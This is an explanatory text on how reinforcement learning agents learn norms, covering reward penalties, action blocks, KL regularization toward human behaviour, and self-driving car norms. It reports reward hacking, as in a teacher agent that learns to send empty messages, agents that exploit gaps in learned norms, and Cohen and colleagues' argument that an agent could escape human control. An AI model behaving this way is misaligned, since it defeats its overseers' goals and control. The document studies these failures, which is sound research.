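Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering beats the training-time method on ethical behavior. The steered agents committed slightly fewer violations, but their game scores fell much more. Penalizing harmful choices during training reduced violations by 56 points and game score by 2, while steering at α = 0.5 reduced violations by 62 points and game score by 14. At α = 1, the steered agent played no better than chance. Steering is more useful when a designer wants to reduce one kind of harm in an agent that has already finished training.

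Reducing one harm can increase another. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. When the researchers used the same method to steer the agents from the last row toward harm, deception and killing rose almost to the levels of the agent trained only for reward. Anyone who can change the classifier's setting can therefore undo much of the earlier training.

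### A direct test of penalties and blocks

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to steer agents away from immoral actions in 25 text adventure games. Students spent six months labeling harmful and helpful actions in the games' source code. In one design, the agent lost 0.5 points of reward for each immoral action. In the other, when choosing what to do, it subtracted 10 from the estimated value of each immoral action, which almost always ruled the action out. The researchers identified immoral actions using either the labels or a language model trained on written moral judgments.

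The immorality score adds up the severity of harmful actions in an episode. An agent with neither measure scored 3.13.

| Design | With the true labels | With the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 1.26 | 2.15 |
| Near-block | 0.13 | 1.90 |

With the true labels, the near-block removed 96 percent of the immorality and the penalty removed 60 percent. With the language model, the near-block removed only 39 percent and the penalty 31 percent. The near-block therefore depended much more on the quality of the norm, and it lost most of its advantage over the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues report only one size of penalty, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap further.

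Nearly blocking immoral actions hardly reduced the agents' progress, but none of them got far, earning less than 4 percent of the available score on average. In the expert walkthroughs, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral. A more capable agent would reach more puzzles that it could not solve with such actions blocked.

### What each design requires

If residents change the rule about the snack line, a robot with the old norm in its reward needs more training. A robot that applies the norm only when choosing an action needs a new classifier or setting instead. The second approach can save a lot of computation, since Mujtaba and colleagues needed several hours to train each agent for each game.

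Adding the norm only after training can make a robot plan poorly. The robot still heads for the front of the line, because its plans count the points it would get by pushing in. A filter can stop it from pushing in, but it may then hover by the counter because it never learned to go to the back. A robot trained with the penalty or the block learns to go straight to the back of the line.

An agent's decisions are easier to inspect when the norm is applied at the moment of choice, because an engineer can log the reward policy's preferences and how much the classifier changed them. When a policy is trained on a combined reward, as in MORAL, the engineer can't tell from the policy which reward led to a particular action, even if they can read the weights. Peschl and colleagues accept this loss of interpretability compared with the Pac-Man orchestrator.

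Neither design reliably extends a norm to new situations. Peschl and colleagues found that agents did worse when retrained on a finished norm reward, apparently because the reward worked best in the situations where it was learned. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers did transfer to games they hadn't trained on, with an average accuracy of 88.8 percent. But harmful choices are rare, so even a classifier this accurate can produce many false alarms. For killing, the data had roughly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones. A classifier with the average accuracy and recall would correctly flag about 90 of the positive examples and wrongly flag about 2,200 of the negative ones. Each false alarm would reduce the agent's reward if the classifier were used to penalize actions, or remove a harmless option if it were used to block them.

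Missed breaches are more dangerous because the agent can end up choosing them. Suppose the robot has ten ways to push into the snack line, and the learned norm covers only nine. If the robot is trained with a penalty, it can discover by trial and error that the tenth brings no penalty. A block applied after training can have the same result without any further learning. If the robot prefers all ten ways to waiting, it will take the tenth once the block removes the others. Retraining is worse in one respect, because the robot can also discover ways of pushing in that it didn't know before.

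A penalty during training is the better default for most learned norms in a care home, because a mistaken block can stop the robot from doing its job. Blocks suit the few rules, such as staying out of an occupied bathroom, that staff can state exactly and that leave the robot a safe alternative. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest combining the two, because a reward can account for an action's consequences, which a filter on the action's description may miss.

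## Keeping a reward-seeking agent close to human behavior

A penalty on known breaches fails when the robot finds a way to push into the snack line that the learned norm doesn't cover. A designer can narrow this gap by penalizing whatever people rarely do, even if nobody has worked out which norm it breaks. Behavioral cloning first turns recordings of people into a reference policy, a fixed model of how likely a person is to take each action. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximize

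expected task reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy.

Here λ is the penalty per unit of divergence, whereas in the Pac-Man study it set how weight was split between two rewards. The agent imitates people when λ is very large and only pursues reward when λ = 0. The KL penalty applies to every action, while Wu and Lin's ethics shaping applies only to actions that people strongly favor or almost never take.

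### The solution for a single decision

Let τ(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy, π(a) its probability under the agent's policy, and r(a) its reward. For one decision, the agent maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)),

where the probabilities π(a) must add up to 1. At the best policy, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so the derivative with respect to π(a) is the same for every action:

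r(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ = constant.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(r(a) / λ).

The agent therefore multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's reward. In a task with many steps, the total reward that the agent expects from then on, including later penalties, replaces r(a).

If two actions earn the same reward, the reward factor cancels and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, so the method preserves conventions that the reward does not determine.

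Suppose a designer trains two copies of a robot to pass each other in the hallway. Each gets 1 point if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. Trained on reward alone, they could settle on either side. But if 90 percent of residents step right, and each robot starts out stepping right at the same rate, stepping right earns 0.9 points on average and stepping left earns 0.1. With λ = 0.25, the odds of stepping right become 9 × exp(0.8 / 0.25), or about 220 to 1. The robots adopt the residents' convention and, because of the reward, follow it more consistently than the residents do.

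This works only if λ is large enough. If both robots start out always stepping left and repeatedly adjust to each other, they gradually switch to stepping right when λ is 0.25 but keep stepping left when it is 0.1.

### Human conventions in Diplomacy

Researchers developed much of this approach on games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car has to follow human conventions instead of a solution it worked out by playing against itself. They tested the idea on several games, including Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers and often need one another's support. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

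Imitation models of human players predict moves well but play worse than the people they imitate. Jacob and colleagues added a search for better moves that penalizes KL divergence from the imitation model. In Diplomacy, the resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and played much better. In chess, search raised the accuracy of predicting strong amateurs' moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent, probably because strong players also plan ahead.

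*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to self-play training, in which an agent learns by playing copies of itself. An earlier agent trained without human data had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but played poorly with human-like agents in the full game. The new agent, Diplodocus, plans with a range of λ values to allow for differences in how closely players follow human habits, but it chooses its own moves with a low λ.

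Two versions of the agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, with one program and six people in each game. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. Because these scores measure winning, they show that the agent understood human conventions well enough to benefit from them, but not that it kept a convention when breaking it would have improved its results.

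### Half an hour of human driving

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the method to simulated traffic. They trained their reference policy on 30 minutes of human driving, recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo in 200 nine-second scenes. The agent earned 1 point for getting within 2 meters of its destination and nothing otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed, left the road or arrived. The researchers left traffic rules out of the reward to see whether good driving would emerge from imitation.

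They trained the agent by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy to lower a number called the loss. With λ = 0.06, the training objective was to minimize

(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × KL(τ‖π).

The order of the two policies matters. The Diplomacy agents use KL(π‖τ), which averages log(π / τ) over the agent's actions and so penalizes the agent heavily for doing things that people almost never do. Reversing the order gives KL(τ‖π), which averages log(τ / π) over people's actions, so the heavy penalty is for almost never doing things that people do.

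The table gives results for two tests. In self-play, one policy drives every car in the 200 training scenes. In the harder test, the policy drives one randomly chosen car in each of 10,000 unseen scenes, while the other cars replay recorded human driving.

| Policy | Self-play: reached goal | Self-play: collided | Unseen scenes with human recordings: reached goal | Unseen scenes with human recordings: collided |
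| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned from people | 50% | 14% | 44% | 14% |
| Trained for reward only | 93% | 4% | 67% | 27% |
| Trained with the KL penalty | 93% | 3% | 76% | 15% |

The penalty barely changed the results when the agents drove among copies of themselves. When they drove among recorded human drivers, it nearly halved collisions and helped more cars reach their destinations. The reward-only agent may have learned habits that work among its copies but that human drivers don't share, which would explain the difference. The penalized agent collided about as often as the cloned policy but reached far more destinations and went off the road half as often.

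Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured human-likeness by comparing each car's path with the human driver's path. The average distance was 0.54 with the penalty, 1.32 without it and 0.31 for the cloned policy. These figures come from self-play on the training scenes, so they are weak evidence of how human-like the agent is on unfamiliar roads.

The agent also avoided some mistakes in the demonstrations. Because of noise in the data, replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12 percent of the time, but the penalized agent left the road on only 2 to 4 percent of attempts. Cornelisse and Vinitsky describe this as a natural correction for bad actions. It works because an agent that leaves the road loses the reward for arriving. For the same reason, the agent will drop a human courtesy that reduces its reward.

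### Adding more simulation and varying the human data

The first study trained on only 200 scenes because its simulator was slow. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a much faster one. Its agents trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They earned 1 point for arriving and lost 1 for a collision or leaving the road. The penalty was again KL(τ‖π), with λ = 0.075.

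The researchers cloned reference policies from different amounts of human driving and tested the resulting agents among recorded drivers in 10,000 unseen scenes. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if it was moving toward a vehicle in front of it.

| Human driving data | Any collision | At-fault collision | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
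| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made no clear difference. A pure imitation model called SMART, trained on 52 days of driving, had an at-fault rate of 1.6 percent. But the penalized agents left the road about twice as often as the agent without human data. The penalty made the agent safer for other drivers but did not reduce its failures overall, since collisions and road departures added up to 3.4 percent with 30 minutes of data and 3.3 percent without any.

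Total collisions increased when the reference policy was cloned from ten minutes of data, perhaps because that policy was poor. It predicted the exact human action in 23 percent of held-out cases, compared with 53 percent for the policy cloned from 30 hours of data.

The agents also relied on more human data than the half hour of driving. Self-play used road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. When it used only 10 scenes, the at-fault rate was 14 percent, even with the 30-minute reference policy. Cornelisse and colleagues report this result and point out that such information is cheaper to collect than driving data.

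One of the two main measures of human-likeness was a realism score from a Waymo competition, which compares features such as speed, acceleration and distance to nearby objects with human recordings. The agent scored 0.680 without human data and 0.725 with 30 minutes of it. More data did not raise the score further. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but crashed more often, so a higher realism score does not necessarily mean better driving.

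The other measure splits a car's deviation from the human trajectory into sideways error and error along the path, which is how far ahead or behind the car is at each moment. With the penalty, the average sideways error fell from 2.39 to 1.27 meters and the error along the path from 13.33 to 5.56 meters. Most of this change came from slower driving. The reward-only agents rushed because a discount factor makes an early arrival worth more. Their trips took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the penalized agents. In videos, the penalized agents also kept longer following distances, cut in less and yielded more at intersections.

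Both studies used recorded drivers, who can't react, so some collisions happened because a recorded car drove into the agent. Neither tested the agents with live drivers. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the best-performing agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent.

### Why closeness is not a prohibition

An agent can stay fairly close to human behavior and still break a norm much more often than people do. Suppose people break a rule 5 percent of the time, a breach gains 1 unit of reward, and λ = 0.25. Under KL(π‖τ), the solution above gives

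0.05 × exp(4) / (0.05 × exp(4) + 0.95) ≈ 0.74.

The agent breaks the rule about 74 percent of the time. In general, the log odds of a breach are the human log odds plus the gain divided by λ, so the agent breaks a rule more often than people do whenever breaking it is profitable.

With KL(τ‖π), the derivative condition is r(a) + λτ(a) / π(a) = m, where m is the same for every action, so

π(a) = λτ(a) / (m − r(a)).

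Choosing m so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives a breach rate of about 77 percent. The two directions give similar breach rates here but diverge when people break the rule less often.

| People break the rule | Agent with KL(π‖τ) | Agent with KL(τ‖π) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of the time | 74% | 77% |
| 1% of the time | 36% | 75% |
| 0.1% of the time | 5% | 75% |
| Never | 0% | 75% |

The last row shows why the direction of the KL divergence matters so much for norms. An action that people never take adds nothing to KL(τ‖π). The agent is penalized only for taking the normal action less often, and a reward of 1 unit for a breach outweighs that penalty. If people never break the rule, the agent breaks it with probability 1 − λ / gain when the gain exceeds λ, and never otherwise. KL(π‖τ) can work as a prohibition because it is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that has zero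 probability under the reference policy. But a cloned neural network rarely assigns any action a probability of exactly zero.

These figures are only a rough guide to the driving agents, which receive a small penalty at every step of a trip. There was reason to match everything people do in the driving studies, since a realistic simulated driver should sometimes hesitate or take the slower lane. For a norm that people almost always follow, KL(π‖τ) is the better choice.

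Raising λ reduces breaches but also suppresses harmless improvements. Under KL(π‖τ), λ must be at least 1.34 to keep the breach rate in the 5 percent example below 10 percent. The same λ would also stop a care-home robot from using a quicker hallway that staff avoid only because it has no windows. A designer who knows the norm can do better by adding a separate penalty for breaking it. If this penalty is 2 units per breach, the net reward for a breach is −1, and the agent with λ = 0.25 breaks the rule only 0.1 percent of the time. The KL penalty can then preserve the conventions that nobody listed.

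### When the reference is only a guess about people

So far we have assumed that the reference policy gives the true probabilities of people's actions. In practice, it is a model learned from limited data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this makes the penalty unreliable for a capable agent, even if the model is ideal. They worry most about an agent that maximizes its reward by escaping human control.

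Suppose nurses never push a resident aside, but a cloned policy does so with a probability of 1 percent, and the agent matches the cloned policy exactly. The agent's divergence from the cloned policy is zero, but its divergence from the nurses, KL(π‖τ), is infinite. Training a good imitator makes KL(nurses‖imitator) small, but this does not limit how far the agent can diverge from the nurses.

Their main theorem is about a Bayesian imitator that assigns a prior probability to every computable way the trusted person might behave, with higher probabilities for shorter programs.

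1. Take any program that predicts the person well. Another program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn the agent nearly the maximum reward.
2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only a little longer. If it needs 20 extra bits, its prior probability is 1/2²⁰ of the first one's, or about one in a million.
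3. The event has never happened, so both programs fit the recordings equally well, and the imitator cannot rule out the second one.
4. Once the event happens, the agent can follow the second program for the rest of its life. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most about log(2²⁰), or 14.

With λ = 0.25, a divergence of 14 reduces the reward by 3.5 units, which a long-lived agent could quickly regain. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. The fire alarm's first ring might be one, if the alarm never went off while a designer was recording the care home. Cohen and colleagues prove that as recordings are added, the complexity of the simplest such event left grows extremely slowly.

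The paper acknowledges that no real system considers every possible program. The theorem also shows only that a harmful policy with a small penalty exists, so an agent would still have to find it. But the argument identifies a real weakness of imitation in unfamiliar situations. A well-calibrated model of people must remain uncertain about what they would do there, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that uncertainty.

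### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this problem in a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, so the human behavior it had learned from was ordinary written text rather than demonstrations by teachers.

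The researchers gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation instead of setting a λ. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model processes. They measured divergence in the direction KL(π‖τ).

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then also sent empty replies, each of which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget at the start of the conversation. Once both sides had gone silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10, it could only partly establish this pattern.

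Another language model compared transcripts and rated Mixtral's own teaching above that of the agents with a budget of 20 in 89 percent of cases. Longer conversations with the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token but did not make silence less frequent. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track the total divergence, because a small average can hide a permanent change in behavior.

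A KL divergence of 10 is enough to make something that happens in about one in 22,000 conversations happen in all of them. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training text has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of the people who wrote the text than from Mixtral's. This is plausible, but they didn't count such conversations. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the theorem's assumption that high-reward policies tend to be simple. It does show that an agent can switch to simple, unhelpful behavior within a modest KL budget.

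### An anchor that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of still-plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help.

Suppose the fire alarm rings during a snack round. Under one plausible model, nurses stop the round with 90 percent probability and carry on with 10 percent; under another, the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it assigns 60 percent to stopping, 10 percent to carrying on and the remaining 30 percent to asking a nurse. If any plausible model assigns zero probability to carrying on, the agent incurs an infinite penalty for doing so.

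If the set contains an accurate model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues summarize the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

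Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and the researchers had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that training several models might be a first step, but are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The agent also needs someone to ask, though in theory it asks less often over time.

The proposal protects against actions that the trusted person would never take, but it is much less effective at preventing violations of norms that people sometimes break. If nurses break a rule 5 percent of the time, the agent in the earlier example could still break it 74 percent of the time, even with a perfect model of the nurses.

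*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to correct the reward instead, by training language models with a reward model that gives low estimates where it might be wrong. Policies trained on this reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, although they moved far from the reference policy. This method is useful when the agent might exploit mistakes in a learned reward. It wouldn't replace the penalty in the driving studies, where the agent had to learn from the reference policy what the reward left out.

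### When the reference policy is too sure of itself

A reference policy can also be too confident in unfamiliar situations, which causes problems during training. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that choose continuous movements. The reference policies predict an average action and a variance, which represents how much the demonstrator's actions differ from that average. Ideally the variance would grow in situations unlike the demonstrations, but in neural networks trained in the usual way, it shrank toward zero.

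A small reference variance makes the penalty very large. KL(π‖τ), the direction used here, includes the squared difference between the two policies' average actions, divided by twice the reference variance. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 when the variance is 0.01 and 125 when it is 0.001. The penalty then pushes the agent strongly to copy a prediction that may be wrong.

To test this, the researchers lowered only the variance of a reference policy, keeping its average actions fixed. The penalties and training updates grew very large, and the agents learned poorly or got worse. The demonstrators in these walking and running tasks were trained programs, not people.

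Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because training still pushed the agent just as strongly toward bad predictions. Combining several networks did not reliably solve it either. The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a simulated door-opening task, they tested different variances while keeping the average actions the same. The agent succeeded nearly every time with the Gaussian process's variances, but at most 20 percent of the time with those from neural networks. With 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process made each round of training take about four times as long.

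The driving agents are less prone to this failure because they choose from a fixed list of actions and use KL(τ‖π), which doesn't make training updates explode in the same way. An overconfident reference policy can still pull them toward a bad action. Cornelisse and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how sensitive the method is to the quality of the reference policy.

Rudner and colleagues' remedy suits a robot learning to open a door, because weaker guidance in situations unlike the demonstrations leaves it free to explore. For a robot meant to follow norms, that freedom is the risk Cohen and colleagues warn about. In an unfamiliar part of the care home, an overconfident reference policy would hold the robot to a bad guess, while an uncertain one would leave it free to pursue the task reward. A robot carrying a tray of snacks can usually stop and ask a nurse, but a car in moving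 traffic needs a safe default its designers have chosen in advance.

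## Learning the norms of driving

Designers of self-driving cars must decide which human driving habits the cars should copy. Recordings of traffic reflect a mix of three kinds of norms: traffic law, informal custom and safety margins. Informal custom covers what the law leaves vague, such as how drivers take turns at a merge. Safety margins are the distances and speeds that leave room for mistakes.

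At a stop sign, the law requires a full stop at the line. Custom helps settle who goes first when two drivers arrive at nearly the same moment. The safety margin determines how far away a crossing car must be before it is safe to pull out.

### What recordings of a stop sign contain

Recordings of human drivers are least useful for learning the law. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded drivers stop fully at a stop sign and 80 roll through at 3 mph. A model cloned from them will roll through at least 80 percent of the time, whether it averages their speeds, samples from their actions or picks the most common one. More recordings won't fix this, but a designer can look up the law. The car still needs the recordings to predict other drivers, most of whom won't stop fully.

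Recordings show more about custom. If a driver waiting to cross passes up gaps of three and four seconds and takes one of six, the smallest gap they will accept is probably between four and six seconds. People aren't that consistent, though. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of driver models, describes drift-diffusion models, in which a driver gathers noisy evidence, such as how fast an approaching car seems to loom, until the evidence reaches a threshold for going or for waiting. These models can reproduce the occasional dangerously late decision, but they mostly handle choices between two options and are hard to calibrate from everyday driving. Recordings also leave out part of the norm, because they may show that the approaching driver had to brake but not whether that driver thought the move was rude.

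Safety margins are also difficult to learn because crashes are rare. Suppose that pulling out with a certain gap causes a crash once in 100,000 attempts. A set of 10,000 recordings has about a 90 percent chance of containing no crash, so the gap will probably look safe. Designers have to get margins from braking distances and crash statistics as well as from what drivers usually do without crashing.

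### Estimating how much drivers care about each other

Yielding depends partly on how much a driver cares about other people's time. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, measure this with social value orientation, a concept from psychology. It is an angle φ that sets how a driver weighs their own reward against someone else's:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

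At 0° the driver is egoistic and cares only about their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weighs their own reward and the other person's equally, and at 90° only the other person's reward counts. At −45° the driver is competitive and benefits from the other person's loss.

Suppose an oncoming driver could slow down to let someone turn left. This would delay the oncoming driver by two seconds and save the other driver five. Slowing down is worthwhile if 5 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ. This is true when φ is above about 22°, so a prosocial driver would yield but an egoistic one wouldn't.

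Drivers can't tell the car their angle, so the car estimates it from their movements.

1. The researchers use inverse reinforcement learning on recordings of human drivers to estimate what drivers want, apart from their concern for others.
2. For each possible angle, the car predicts how the driver will move. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own.
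3. It compares each prediction with what the driver does. The likelihood of an angle falls along a bell curve as the distance between the predicted and actual paths grows.
4. It repeats this as the driver moves.

If the bell curve has a standard deviation of one meter, and the egoistic prediction is off by two meters while the prosocial one is off by one, the observation is exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 times as likely under the prosocial angle as under the egoistic one. If the two angles started out equally probable, the car now gives the prosocial one a probability of 82 percent.

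Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges by human drivers on a congested stretch of US Highway 101. The table shows the mean squared error in position relative to the simplest method.

| Assumption about other drivers | Relative error |
| --- | --- |
| They keep to their lanes and don't react | 1.00 |
| They react, and everyone is egoistic | 0.947 |
| They react, with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
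| They react, with an angle updated throughout | 0.753 |

The researchers describe this as a 25 percent reduction in error. Because the errors are squared, the typical distance between prediction and reality fell by about 13 percent (1 − √0.753). Most of the improvement came from the angle rather than from letting drivers react to one another.

The angle describes what a driver is doing at the moment better than it describes their character. In one merge, a driver looked egoistic while blocking another car, prosocial a few seconds later when dropping back, and egoistic again after closing the gap. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the drivers around them, but even a considerate driver has to push in when their lane is ending.

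*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises another problem: some rewards can't be separated into one's own and the other person's. Avoiding a collision, for example, benefits both drivers, so a driver who brakes to avoid one may be generous or just careful.

The angle also can't distinguish a norm from a preference. Where custom requires cars from two lanes to take turns, a driver who lets one car in because others expect it will look like one who does it out of kindness. The angle is therefore more useful for predicting what drivers will do than for learning what they owe one another. It also doesn't determine how the car should use its predictions. A car that knows who will yield could cut in front of the most considerate drivers. Schwarting and colleagues suggest giving a cooperative car a prosocial angle, but also say it could become more competitive when it merges.

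### What makes an encounter go well

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, looked for rules that separate successful encounters from failed ones. They recruited 96 adults for a computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on crossing paths. Players could only speed up or slow down, and a round lasted about six seconds. Each player started with 50 points and lost some for time spent changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50 points. If they collided, both lost all their points, and then the driver lost another 100 and the pedestrian 150.

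Participants came in groups of three. In each round, two played each other while the third played a program, and nobody knew who their partner was. The researchers compared the 3,456 rounds between people by the players' combined score and identified three principles.

The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. A neural network estimated the probabilities that the pedestrian would cross first, that the vehicle would, and that they would collide. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1.58 bits when all three outcomes are equally likely and 0.54 bits when their probabilities are 90, 8 and 2 percent. Entropy fell quickly in the best rounds and stayed high until late in rounds that ended in collisions.

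Another principle is that one player should claim priority while the other yields. Yang and colleagues measured this by calculating a social value orientation for each player and checking whether the two angles added up to 90°. But they calculated the angles from speeds, and their formulas imply that

tan θ₁ × tan θ₂ = exp(2m − v₁ − v₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles, v₁ and v₂ are the players' current speeds on a common scale, and m is the average speed on that scale. The angles add up to 90° when the product is 1, which happens whenever the two speeds average m. Two players who both keep to the average speed therefore count as perfectly aligned, even if they are about to collide. The measure detects that both players are going fast or both slow, which is useful, but it says little about their values.

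The remaining principle is that players should recognize who has the advantage. The player who started closer or faster tended to go first. The vehicle also tended to go first, even when neither player had a head start.

The researchers wrote these principles into the instructions for a language model. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. In games with 24 new participants, this agent and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as pairs whose agent had only a description of the game, and 43 percent more than two people playing each other.

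Much of that second gain didn't require the principles. The agent with the principles scored only 12 percent higher than an agent instructed to put avoiding collisions first, so the cautious agent must have outscored the human pairs by about 28 percent (1.43 / 1.12). The people also had a reason not to maximize their combined score, because their pay depended on how they ranked against other participants.

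Yang and colleagues also trained agents to imitate the human players, then had all the agents play one another without people. None of the imitators matched the agent with the principles. The one trained only on the best rounds did worse than those trained on a wider range, perhaps because its training data had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. This is another drawback of filtering demonstrations. The researchers conclude that agents can't learn the logic of human coordination by imitation, but they tested only small networks trained on one game.

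A more basic concern is that a high score shows that the players coordinated well, not that anyone approves of how they did it. The instructions encouraged the vehicle to be more assertive because it lost fewer points in a collision. On a real street, that rule would let drivers press their advantage over people they could kill, although the law often requires drivers to yield at a crosswalk.

### Rolling stops and traffic violations

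In 2022, Tesla recalled a function in the United States that let its cars roll slowly through some stop signs. Engineers had designed the function deliberately, so the recall is a better example of what happens when a company decides to match a common but illegal practice. It isn't evidence that the cars learned a bad habit from human drivers.

In more recent investigations, the cause of the violations is less clear. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which requires a driver to watch the road. The agency had received dozens of reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). The investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles and included 62 complaints by December.

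NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a newer case, opened on October 9, 2026. A petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It concerns about 1,000 vehicles and four reports, none involving a crash, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant it. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation to an engineering analysis, but Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that it is about poor visibility, so it shouldn't count as evidence about traffic norms.

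None of these accounts lists imitation as a cause. A car can run a red light because it misread its signal or followed another lane's. Investigators could look for signs of imitation by comparing the car's violations with those of local drivers. Many drivers in the AAA survey admitted to running lights that had just turned red, so a car that mostly did the same might have learned it from people. If it ran lights that had been red for half a minute, a perception problem would be more likely. Driving on the wrong side of the road is also hard to attribute to imitation, because people rarely do it.

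### Whether people want a car that drives like them

One way to choose among lawful driving styles is to copy the car's owner. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether owners would like the result. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. They later returned as passengers and rode parts of the route in four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out quirks in the steering.

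On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. But they also tended to prefer whichever style they thought was theirs. The defensiveness of their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, but their actual style had a correlation of only 0.40 with the style they thought was theirs. On each task, between 46 and 67 percent of participants failed to identify their own driving. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, though it was replaying their own drive.

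The study was small, and its mostly young participants sat in front of a projection screen with no sensation of motion. The preference for more defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another task, several participants drove more defensively than the "defensive" car and still preferred that car. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat someone's driving as a demonstration of the ride they want. Basu and colleagues suggest using other kinds of feedback as well.

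Passengers' preferences also aren't enough to determine how the car should treat people outside it. Even if a passenger enjoys passing close to cyclists, the cyclists' preferences still matter.

### Ranking law, safety and custom

Designers need some way to rank these norms when they conflict. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that gives a possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked.

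Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some rule of higher priority. Suppose a car reaches a stop sign with another car behind it. The first car can stop fully or roll through at 3 mph.

| Rule, highest priority first | Full stop | Rolling through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions (impact speed in mph) | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at stop signs (speed at the line in mph) | 0 | 3 |
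| Don't delay the driver behind (extra seconds) | 1 | 0 |

The full stop causes more delay than rolling through but complies better with the stop-sign rule, which has higher priority, so the full stop ranks higher. It would still rank higher if it delayed the other driver by a minute. If the designer swapped the priorities of the last two rules, rolling through would rank higher. If the designer left those two rules unranked, neither maneuver would rank above the other, and the car's planning software could choose either.

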